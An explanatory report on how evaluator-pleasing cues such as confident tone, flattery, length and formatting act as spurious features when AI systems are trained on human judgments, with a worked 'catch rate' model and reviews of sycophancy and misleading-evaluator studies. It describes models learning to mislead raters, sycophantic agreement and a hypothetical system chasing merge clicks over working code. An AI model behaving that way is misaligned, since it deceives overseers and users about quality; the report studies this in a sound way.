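# When looking good and being good come apart: evaluator-pleasing cues as spurious features in AI training

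## Spurious features, minority groups and training on human judgments

Developers train AI assistants partly on human opinion. People read several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. The overseer is whoever does the judging, either a person or a second model standing in for one. Overseers respond to quality, meaning whether an answer is correct, honest and useful. They also respond to cues, which are features such as a confident tone or length that please the reader without making the answer better. Cues and quality usually go together, so an overseer who favours confident, thorough-looking answers will usually pick the better one. In the small share of answers where they don't, a model that has learned to please may do something its developers never wanted.

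Researchers in image and text classification study a similar problem called spurious correlation. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can reach high accuracy by relying on a feature that accompanies the right category in most of the training data but does not determine it. The classifier then fails on the few examples where that feature points to the wrong category. Judging whether evaluator-pleasing cues are a case of this requires some familiarity with spurious correlation, training on human judgments, and experiments in which a less capable model supervises a more capable one.

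### Birds on the wrong background

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds, such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The remaining 5% of each have the opposite background by design.

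The bird is the core feature, which determines the true answer. The background is the spurious feature, which is only correlated with the true answer in the training data. A spurious feature can still be informative. Guessing from the background alone would give the right answer for about 95% of these pictures, so a model can easily learn to rely on it.

Crossing the type of bird with the type of background gives four groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) write each group as a pair (*y*, *a*), where *y* is the label, *a* is the spurious attribute, and each is either 1 or −1. In the majority groups *a* = *y*. In the minority groups *a* = −*y*, which reverses the usual link between background and bird. The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. The other counts below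 follow roughly from the 95/5 split.

| Group | Training images | Kind | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | majority | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | majority | 100% |
| Landbird on water | about 185 | minority | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | minority | 0% |

The background-only rule averages 95% accuracy but gets every minority image wrong. Average accuracy hides these errors almost completely, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. To measure it precisely, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in the test set. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

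Their results show how far worst-group accuracy can fall below average accuracy. They trained a standard image network to minimise average error until it classified every training image correctly, including the minority images. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so a model can misjudge 40% of them and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background-only rule would achieve.

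Birds on the wrong background are not especially hard to recognise, but ordinary training made poor use of the information in the pictures. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, with an average of 93.5%, by training on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss and tuning the training carefully.

The effect also appears in datasets other than the pasted birds. In a set of celebrity photos used to train models to recognise blond hair, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, and a model with an average accuracy of 94.8% scored 41.1% on its worst group. In a third dataset, the model must decide whether one sentence in a pair contradicts the other. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nothing" in contradictions, so these words became a spurious feature. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy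 was 65.7%. This case is perhaps the closest to this report's subject, because the misleading pattern came from the habits of the people who produced the data.

Waterbirds is still used as a benchmark. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, kept the same training and test split, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group and average accuracy on the dataset. The 2025 paper also includes a run on a version with corrected labels, so the original labels contain some mistakes. But each label came from the bird's species, and the researchers chose the background separately. The mistakes are therefore about species, and a waterbird in a forest is labeled "waterbird" just as reliably as one on a lake.

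### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human judgments usually starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer watched pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers then fitted a scoring function to these choices. They likened its scores to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

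In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and gave the method its familiar form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, one for every possible pair.

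These comparisons go into fitting a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The fitting minimises the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the answer the overseer preferred (the winner), and *y_l* is the answer the overseer passed over. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The logistic function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that the overseer would choose *y_w*, and 𝔼 is the average over all comparisons. If the two scores are equal, the estimate is 50% and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, the estimate rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If the winner scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the fitting procedure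 adjusts the scores to reduce it.

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this model assumes every item has a hidden strength and that observed choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The loss includes the answer the overseer chose and the one they rejected, but not the quality of either answer or the reasons for the choice. Suppose that overseers, faced with two answers of equal substance, pick the more confident one 88% of the time. A score difference of 2 in favour of the confident answer fits this behaviour, so a reward model that learns this difference is working as designed.

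Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. When the researchers trained reward models on some groups of contractors and tested them on a group left out, the models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups in training. So the reward models had learned preferences the contractors shared, not the quirks of individuals. These figures don't show whether the shared preferences were for quality.

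The reward model's scores are then used to train the language model, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The objective also includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the starting model wrote, and its scores become unreliable for other kinds of answers.

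The method worked by the usual measure, since contractors preferred the largest trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, the trained models invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raising approval had evidently raised some kinds of quality too, though contractors also identified the invented facts.

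Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the reward model. Their method (DPO) rests on a piece of algebra. Given the penalty for drift, the best possible policy for any reward function has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

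$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

where π is the policy and π_0 the starting model. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is the same loss as before, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores, and developers can minimise it directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training.

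DPO removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning stage used in RLHF, but it uses the same human comparisons, and they enter the loss in the same way. A cue that raters share a liking for, such as confidence, therefore reaches the policy with either method.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the true reward, which developers want to maximise (whether a program is correct, say), from the rating a human evaluator gives under time pressure and the automatic score that stands in for that rating during training. The score replaces the rating because developers can compute it for as many answers as they like, while each human rating takes an evaluator's time. Measuring the true reward requires experts without a time limit, which is impractical on a large scale.

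### Weak teachers and strong students

This gap should widen as models improve. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human overseers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, or even whether it is safe to run. This situation is hard to study experimentally because researchers can't check how well the training worked if nobody can judge the answers.

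Burns and colleagues got around it by moving everything down a level. Instead of humans who supervise a superhuman model, they studied a small model that supervises a large one, on tasks where the correct answers are known. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and then had it label new examples, mistakes and all. The large model, the student, learned from the teacher's labels. Another copy of the large model learned from correct labels, to show what it could do under ideal supervision. The outcome measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

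$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the figure is one half. If the student only matches the teacher, the figure is zero.

It is not obvious that a student should ever score above zero, since it is trained to imitate the teacher. The hope is that a large pretrained model already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels need only indicate which task to perform. For example, a model that can write complicated code plausibly has some knowledge of whether the code does what the user asked.

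The hope was partly met. On 22 language classification tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels in that task were human preferences, so even the ceiling measures agreement with overseers rather than quality.

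This setup is useful for studying cues for two reasons. The teacher's mistakes depend on the particular example rather than occurring at random, as would those of an overseer swayed by confident prose. The experimenters also have the correct answers, so they can see whether the student has copied the mistakes or corrected them. Burns and colleagues compare their problem to the work on minority groups, and call it a particularly difficult case because nobody knows the bias in advance. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) has since combined the two setups.

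Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiments differ from human oversight. First, future models will probably have learned to represent human behaviour in great detail, so they may imitate a human overseer's errors more easily than a strong "student" model imitates the errors of the small model that labels its training data. Second, the students had already been trained on human writing in which people solve the kinds of task used in the experiments. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in such writing, so weak labels might have more trouble drawing it out. Both differences suggest that the results make human oversight look more promising than it is. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the limits of the approach mainly to the teacher and the training objective, which makes the quality of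 the labels important.

A confident tone may mislead a human overseer as a water background misleads a bird classifier. Confident answers are usually correct, and birds pictured over water are usually waterbirds, but some confident answers are false and some birds over water are landbirds. An overseer judging an answer resembles the classifier, and may rely on tone instead of correctness. But the overseer also supplies the training labels, whereas the bird labels come from a species list and don't depend on the background. How far the parallel holds therefore depends on whether the overseer labels confident false answers as correct.

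## Four groups of answers, and who labels them correctly

Pairing birds with backgrounds gave four groups of pictures. Answers also form four groups if each one is either good or bad and either looks good or looks bad to the overseer. An answer looks good only if it has the cue, such as a confident tone. The counts in this table are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Answers | Kind | Waterbirds counterpart |
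|---|---|---|---|
| Good and looks good | 450 | majority | waterbird on water |
| Bad and looks bad | 450 | majority | landbird on land |
| Bad but looks good | 60 | minority | landbird on water |
| Good but looks bad | 40 | minority | waterbird on land |

The cue matches quality in 900 of the 1,000 answers, so an overseer with no time to check them could judge by tone alone and still label 90% correctly. The cue is misleading in the other 100. Mislabeling one of the 60 confident wrong answers rewards the policy for a mistake, and mislabeling one of the 40 unsure-sounding correct answers punishes it for being right.

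Real answers have many cues, and an answer can be long without being confident. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. The table combines the cues into a single impression, which is enough to define the analogy.

### Correct, missing and wrong labels

The analogy has three versions. The labels of the 100 misleading answers can be correct but few, missing from the training data, or wrong because the overseer followed the cue.

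The minority labels in Waterbirds are few and mostly correct. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that earlier researchers found errors in about 4% of the species labels in CUB, the collection that supplied the bird photographs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the original script searched species names for the letters "tern", so it also labeled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, as waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues chose backgrounds according to the label, so about 95% of these birds were placed on water. They are landbirds on water whose wrong label matches the background, although the error came from the species name.

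A whole group can be mislabeled when its labelers share a mistake. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found that 12.3% of its wildlife images were incorrectly labeled. It reports that 92% of the images in the "kit fox" class show young foxes of other species, because "kit fox" is the name of one species but a "kit" is any young fox. A classifier fitted to those labels does best by answering "kit fox" for every young fox, and it would get full marks on test images with the same labeling error.

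Labels for the misleading cases can also be missing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using only wolf pictures with snow. The classifier then answered "wolf" for any picture with snow. Shah and colleagues also replicated an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent ran to the end even when the researchers moved the coin to the middle. Both "get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training data. If the 100 misleading answers are missing from the example, a rule based on quality and a rule based on the cue both agree with all 900 remaining labels.

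Missing cases are easy to add to training when correct labels are easy to get. Placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the CoinRun agent to find coins anywhere. The game automatically detects when the agent collects the coin, so the new examples had correct rewards. When human overseers judge the answers, new examples help only if the overseers label them by quality.

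A model trained on correct labels can also produce wrong ones. If the fully trained Waterbirds network labeled new pictures to train another model, it would mislabel 40% of its worst group, although its own training labels were almost all correct. Weak-to-strong training also uses a teacher model's labels to train another model, and Liu and colleagues point out that these labels can inherit spurious correlations from both the teacher's training data and the unlabeled examples it labels. A reward model is in a similar position when it scores the policy's answers.

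Research on preference learning does not always distinguish these versions. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) separates spurious features from core ones, which it calls causal. It assumes that changing only the spurious features leaves human preferences unchanged, which means that cues never sway overseers. But one of its examples of how spurious features arise is annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the content is equally good, and those annotators would violate the assumption. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that exploit verbosity or an agreeable tone, which correlate with the preference labels but do not reflect the intended objective. That description fits wrong labels at least as well as correct but scarce ones.

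### The catch rate

The catch rate, *c*, is the share of misleading cases that the overseer labels by quality. Assume for now that the overseer labels all 900 ordinary answers correctly. Two simple rules could predict the overseer's labels: one goes by quality and the other by the cue. Both agree with the overseer on the 900 ordinary answers. Among the 100 misleading ones, the quality rule agrees with the labels the overseer got right, and the cue rule agrees with the rest:

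$$\text{quality rule: } 900 + 100c \qquad\qquad \text{cue rule: } 900 + 100(1-c)$$

| Catch rate | Labels that match the quality rule | Labels that match the cue rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 980 | 920 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 950 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 980 |
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rules tie at *c* = 0.5. Below that, the cue rule predicts the labels better, even though it is no better a guide to quality. It still classifies 900 answers correctly and every misleading one incorrectly. Whether a cue is spurious depends on its relation to the truth, but how well it predicts labels depends on the overseer, so a spurious cue can still be the best predictor of the label. A model that then relies on the cue has fitted its training data well, and has in effect learned to predict the overseer's judgments.

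More data of the same kind does not change which rule matches more labels. If a share *m* of *N* answers is misleading, the quality rule leads by *Nm*(2*c* − 1) labels, which is negative when *c* is below 0.5. Doubling *N* doubles the lead of whichever rule is ahead. Mistakes on the ordinary answers don't affect the lead, because the two rules agree there and each mistake counts equally against both.

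A single catch rate can hide a difference between the two minority groups. Suppose the overseer catches only 30% of the 60 bad answers that look good, but recognises 90% of the 40 good answers that look bad. The overseer then labels 18 + 36 = 54 of these 100 answers correctly, so the quality rule matches 954 of the overseer's labels and the cue rule matches 946. But a third rule, "call an answer good if it is good or looks good", matches 978, including 42 of the 60 and 36 of the 40. A model that learned this rule would approve every bad answer that looks good, even though the overall catch rate is above one half.

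The same reasoning applies to preference data, which consist of comparisons. In a misleading comparison, the better answer looks worse, and *c* is the share of these comparisons in which the overseer still picks the better answer. If a reward model can fit misleading comparisons separately from ordinary ones, the pairwise loss is lowest when the better answer's score exceeds the other's by log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). At *c* = 0.8, the better answer scores 1.39 points higher. At 0.5 the scores are equal, and at 0.2 the worse answer scores 1.39 points higher.

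Wrong labels also distort measurement. Worst-group accuracy exposed the background rule in Waterbirds because the test labels were based on each bird's species. If overseers with a catch rate of zero also labeled the test answers, the cue rule would score 100% in all four groups and the quality rule would score 0% in both minority groups. A developer choosing between models by worst-group accuracy would then pick the one that learned the cue rule.

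A catch rate above 0.5 means only that quality fits the labels better than the other rule does. A trained model may still not use quality, as the Waterbirds results showed.

### Random noise, the wrong signal and the wrong rule

Random label errors do much less harm than the same number of errors concentrated in the misleading cases. Suppose the overseer mislabels 10% of the 1,000 answers at random. The quality rule then matches about 900 labels, and the cue rule matches about 820 (810 on ordinary answers and 10 on misleading ones). If the overseer instead mislabels exactly the 100 misleading answers, the quality rule still matches 900 labels, but the cue rule matches all 1,000. The error rate is 10% in both cases, so you can't tell from it which rule fits the labels better.

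The tie at one half has a counterpart in the theory of label noise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that when the probability of a flipped label varies by input but is below one half for every input, the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels also has the fewest on the true ones, provided the learner can represent any rule. An average below one half is not enough. In the example with separate catch rates, the overseer mislabeled 46% of misleading cases overall but 70% of the bad answers that looked good, so the best predictor of the labels was wrong about that group.

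The guarantee also weakens near the tie. A classifier that falls short of the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels may fall short by more on the true ones. Menon and colleagues show that the shortfall on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the shortfall on the noisy ones, where ρ is the highest flip probability. This limit is five times when ρ = 0.4, which corresponds to a catch rate of 0.6, and ten times when ρ = 0.45.

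Difficulty alone should not push an overseer's error rate above one half. Menon and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect more noise on examples that are intrinsically harder for people to label. But an overseer who finds a question impossible and guesses will still be right about half the time, and the labels then carry no information. A misleading cue can push the error rate above one half, because it pulls many overseers towards the same wrong answer.

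Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. For plain classification error, they show that no method can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the average noise rate, even with more labels of the same kind. One such strong assumption about the data is that the probability of a flipped label is below one half for every input. Whether human overseers satisfy it depends on how strongly the cues sway them.

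AI safety researchers distinguish reward misspecification, where the training signal itself rewards the wrong thing, from goal misgeneralization, where the signal is right but fits more than one rule and the model learns an unintended one. Shah and colleagues separate the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (the signal they train on) and the revealed objective (the goal the model's behaviour reflects). Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

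When a model is trained on human judgments, quality is the ideal objective and the overseer's labels are the design objective. If the labels on misleading cases are correct or missing, a model that follows the cue has misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues treat spurious correlations in image classification as misgeneralization, such as when a skin-lesion classifier was more likely to answer "malignant" if the picture contained a ruler. If the overseer follows the cue in most misleading cases, a model that does the same has correctly learned the design objective, and the labels are at fault.

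*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system. At a catch rate of 0.8, 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so the signal is partly misspecified. But the quality rule still fits the labels better than the cue rule, so a model that follows the cue has also misgeneralized.

Outputs alone often don't show which fault is responsible. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained on human rankings, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". That would be misgeneralization from missing cases. But the labelers were also told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which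 would make the labels wrong. Someone who worked on InstructGPT told Shah and colleagues that the labelers had probably been divided on such questions, which would put the catch rate somewhere in the middle. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

The same ambiguity affects a hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues, in which programmers compare code changes written by an AI system and merge the good ones. The system ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button instead of working code. Shah and colleagues present this as misgeneralization, which is correct if useful code was always the best way to get a click during training. But if the programmers had also merged most of the broken changes that looked fine, "get the click" would have fitted the training data better than "write working code", and the training signal would have been at fault.

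The distinction affects what better capabilities would do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates policies that act incompetently in new situations from policies that competently pursue the wrong goal. It considers a policy that plans using a world model and a reward model. A better world model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model can also make the policy more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Labels with a catch rate below one half produce that kind of bias.

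### Features that are hard to sort

So far each feature has been either core or a cue, but some are hard to classify. The assumption in Moya and colleagues' analysis suggests a two-part test. The first part is to check whether changing only the feature makes the answer better or worse. If it does, the feature is at least partly core. If it doesn't, the second part is to check whether the change still affects the overseer's choice. If so, the labels follow a cue.

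A confident tone can be well calibrated, meaning that the model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right. Suppose 95% of its confident answers are correct, but only 60% of its hesitant ones are. The tone is then good evidence for an overseer, but rewriting a hesitant answer in a confident tone would not make it more correct. With respect to correctness, the tone is therefore both informative and spurious, like the water behind a duck. Honesty complicates this, because the rewritten answer would express more certainty than the model has grounds for. If quality includes honesty, the tone is partly a core feature, and the right tone depends on how reliable the answer is. The tone still misleads in some cases, because 5% of the confident answers are wrong. A single label of "good" or "bad" cannot record both that such an answer was wrong and that its tone was reasonable.

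Clear formatting can make an answer better. Numbered steps in a repair guide help readers find their place again after each step, so an overseer who prefers the numbered version is labeling by quality. Headings on a two-sentence reply add nothing, and bullet points can hide a missing step in an argument, so an overseer who rewards formatting in these cases is following a cue. A developer who treated all formatting as spurious would count some of the overseer's correct choices as errors and underestimate the catch rate.

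The hardest example is a correct answer that nobody can check, such as a very long proof or the million-line program that Burns and colleagues imagine. The overseer can judge it only by its appearance. If it looks good, the overseer will label it correctly, but will give the same label to a false answer that looks just as good. Among such answers the catch rate is zero, because the overseer labels every misleading case by its looks. Nobody can confirm this by counting the misleading cases, since that requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer can let overseers skip what they can't judge, which avoids wrong labels but leaves these cases unlabeled. Users will still ask the finished model such questions, and its training data will contain no labels from which it could learn whether to go by quality or by the cue.

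## Which cues sway human overseers, and how strongly

To estimate a catch rate, a researcher needs answers with misleading cues, the overseer's labels for those answers, and a separate check on which answers are good. Most studies of human raters lack the separate check. They record which answers people chose and what features those answers had, so they can show that long answers win more often but not whether the long answers were better. In a few studies, researchers write the misleading cases themselves. These studies give a catch rate for those cases but can't show how common such cases are in real training data.

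### Confident tone and missed errors

An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives rough estimates of both numbers. Several language models wrote 1,500 answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and unsure in others. Crowdworkers then marked the answers for factual errors and other faults, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Telling a model to sound authoritative might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of fault themselves. The figures below exclude answers that refused the request.

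| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Largest possible share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers | 57% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. This gives an upper bound on the catch rate because it assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. An authoritative answer with a factual error is a bad answer that looks good, and the catch rate for these answers was at most about 9%, far below the tie point of one half. About a quarter of the authoritative answers contained an error. The answers came from 2023 models instructed to sound confident, so neither figure should carry over directly to current systems.

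The ceiling's accuracy also depends on the researchers' own checking, which they describe as useful but not strictly unbiased. The rows also differ in more than tone, since answers written to sound unsure tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. This may have made the remaining errors easier to spot, which could explain some of the drop from 57% to 9%.

The middle row matters as much as the bottom one because, even with no instruction on style, crowdworkers missed about four errors in five. Guessing would have caught about half. But these raters treated an answer as correct until they found a fault, so nearly all of them missed errors that take effort to find. When raters assume that answers are correct by default, difficulty alone can therefore push the share of missed errors above half.

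An error may not change the label much even when people notice it. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark faults in 900 answers and another to give the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing the request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it by much less. Raters' general impressions also affected their judgments about facts. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts were no worse.

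Overall scores rose with how assertive an answer seemed (a correlation of 0.68), but the researchers point out that the effect could run in either direction, because a good answer may simply strike people as more assertive. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations sounded with the model's internal certainty and found a correlation of only 0.064. The correlation is probably weak partly because the researchers prompted for explanations at different levels of assertiveness. Still, the result shows that a developer or user can easily get a tone that is almost unrelated to how sure the model is.

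### Flattery

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the human comparisons that developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset and had GPT-4 judge each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression on those judgments correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

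No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The regression estimates the effect of one feature when two answers match on the rest, so it doesn't give a catch rate, which concerns pairs where the more truthful answer agrees less with the user. Counting the pairs in which the answer GPT-4 judged more truthful also agreed less with the user could give a rough share of misleading comparisons in the same data.

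To test such conflicts directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One answer agrees with the user. To make it as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to pick the best. The other answer corrects the user, with or without an explanation. Every pair is a misleading comparison by design, so the share of choices that go to the correction can be read as a catch rate.

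The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the flattering answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, a catch rate of 5%. It usually scored the correction higher when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. The catch rate therefore depends on the pair of answers as well as on the overseer. The cue is less likely to mislead when the correct answer also looks thorough.

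Human raters compared only the flattering answer and the explained correction. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access, to imitate overseers working outside their expertise. They chose the correction more than half the time overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The dataset is small, and the researchers concede that a few of its "misconceptions" may be true. They also used Claude 2's estimate of how likely each one was to be true as the measure of difficulty, which may not match how hard people find them.

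These raters also had the advantage that the flattery was aimed at somebody else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied people who were flattered themselves, in one study through hypothetical chats and in another through live ones. In both, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. These ratings can't be turned into a catch rate, because nobody independently scored the answers for quality. But a company that collects ratings from its own users is relying on people in the same position, so the crowdworkers' record on misconceptions probably overstates how well those users would do.

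Flattery seems to make answers less accurate only in some situations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four personas, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. All four were about equally accurate on general knowledge. Under conversational pressure, the more sycophantic personas became less accurate or truthful, and the most sycophantic one accepted the user's framing in 71.59% of responses, against 58.83% for a milder version. Misleading flattery would therefore be rare in a dataset of neutral questions and common in one full of users who are wrong and insistent.

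### Length and formatting

Most evidence on length and formatting comes from user votes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed about 50,000 comparisons from a public site where users put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply. Winning replies averaged 192 words and losing replies 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning replies and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning replies and 4.5% of losing ones.

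Stronger models may write longer answers, so votes like these mix up length with model quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) controls for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Answers one standard deviation longer were still rated 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower. Length had the strongest association of any feature, although the survey of participants' priorities had not asked about it.

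That average effect is a weak predictor of individual choices. Weights for length and the other text features, fitted on the first turn of each conversation, predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% (chance is 50%) of 17,908 later pairs in which both answers came from the same model. The effect is smaller in other datasets. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length, sentiment and politeness each had a limited influence on preference.

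None of this shows that voters were wrong. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until answers began to repeat themselves, which is roughly what a careful reader would want. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in a French chatbot arena, found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning answers. It notes that the arena's votes don't directly measure factual accuracy, and that an earlier attempt to adjust a similar ranking for style left unclear whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Without a check on quality, we can't use such votes to estimate the share of misleading cases or the catch rate.

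*JudgmentBench* (2026) does give the share of comparisons in which length was misleading, because its researchers produced outputs at known levels of quality. The longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, so length was misleading in only 0.7%. Raters picked the better output just 66.9% of the time, far less often than if they had always chosen the longer one, so they were not judging by length alone. Most of their mistakes were on pairs where the longer output was better. Those mistakes are not evidence that raters were choosing by quality or by length, since either rule would have led them to the right output.

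Twelve of the raters later returned to judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, making 300 judgments in all. This is the right kind of test for cases where length is misleading, but the researchers warn that their analysis doesn't separate a bias towards length from substantive quality. Shortening an excellent answer may also have removed some of what made it excellent.

### Where people and reward models part

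Apart from the reward model in the misconception test, the studies above concern people's judgments. A reward model can learn a cue from its training labels and then weight it more heavily than the people who wrote those labels did, or favor a cue that those people do not favor at all. Better raters would help with a cue that sways people but might not help with one that sways only the reward model.

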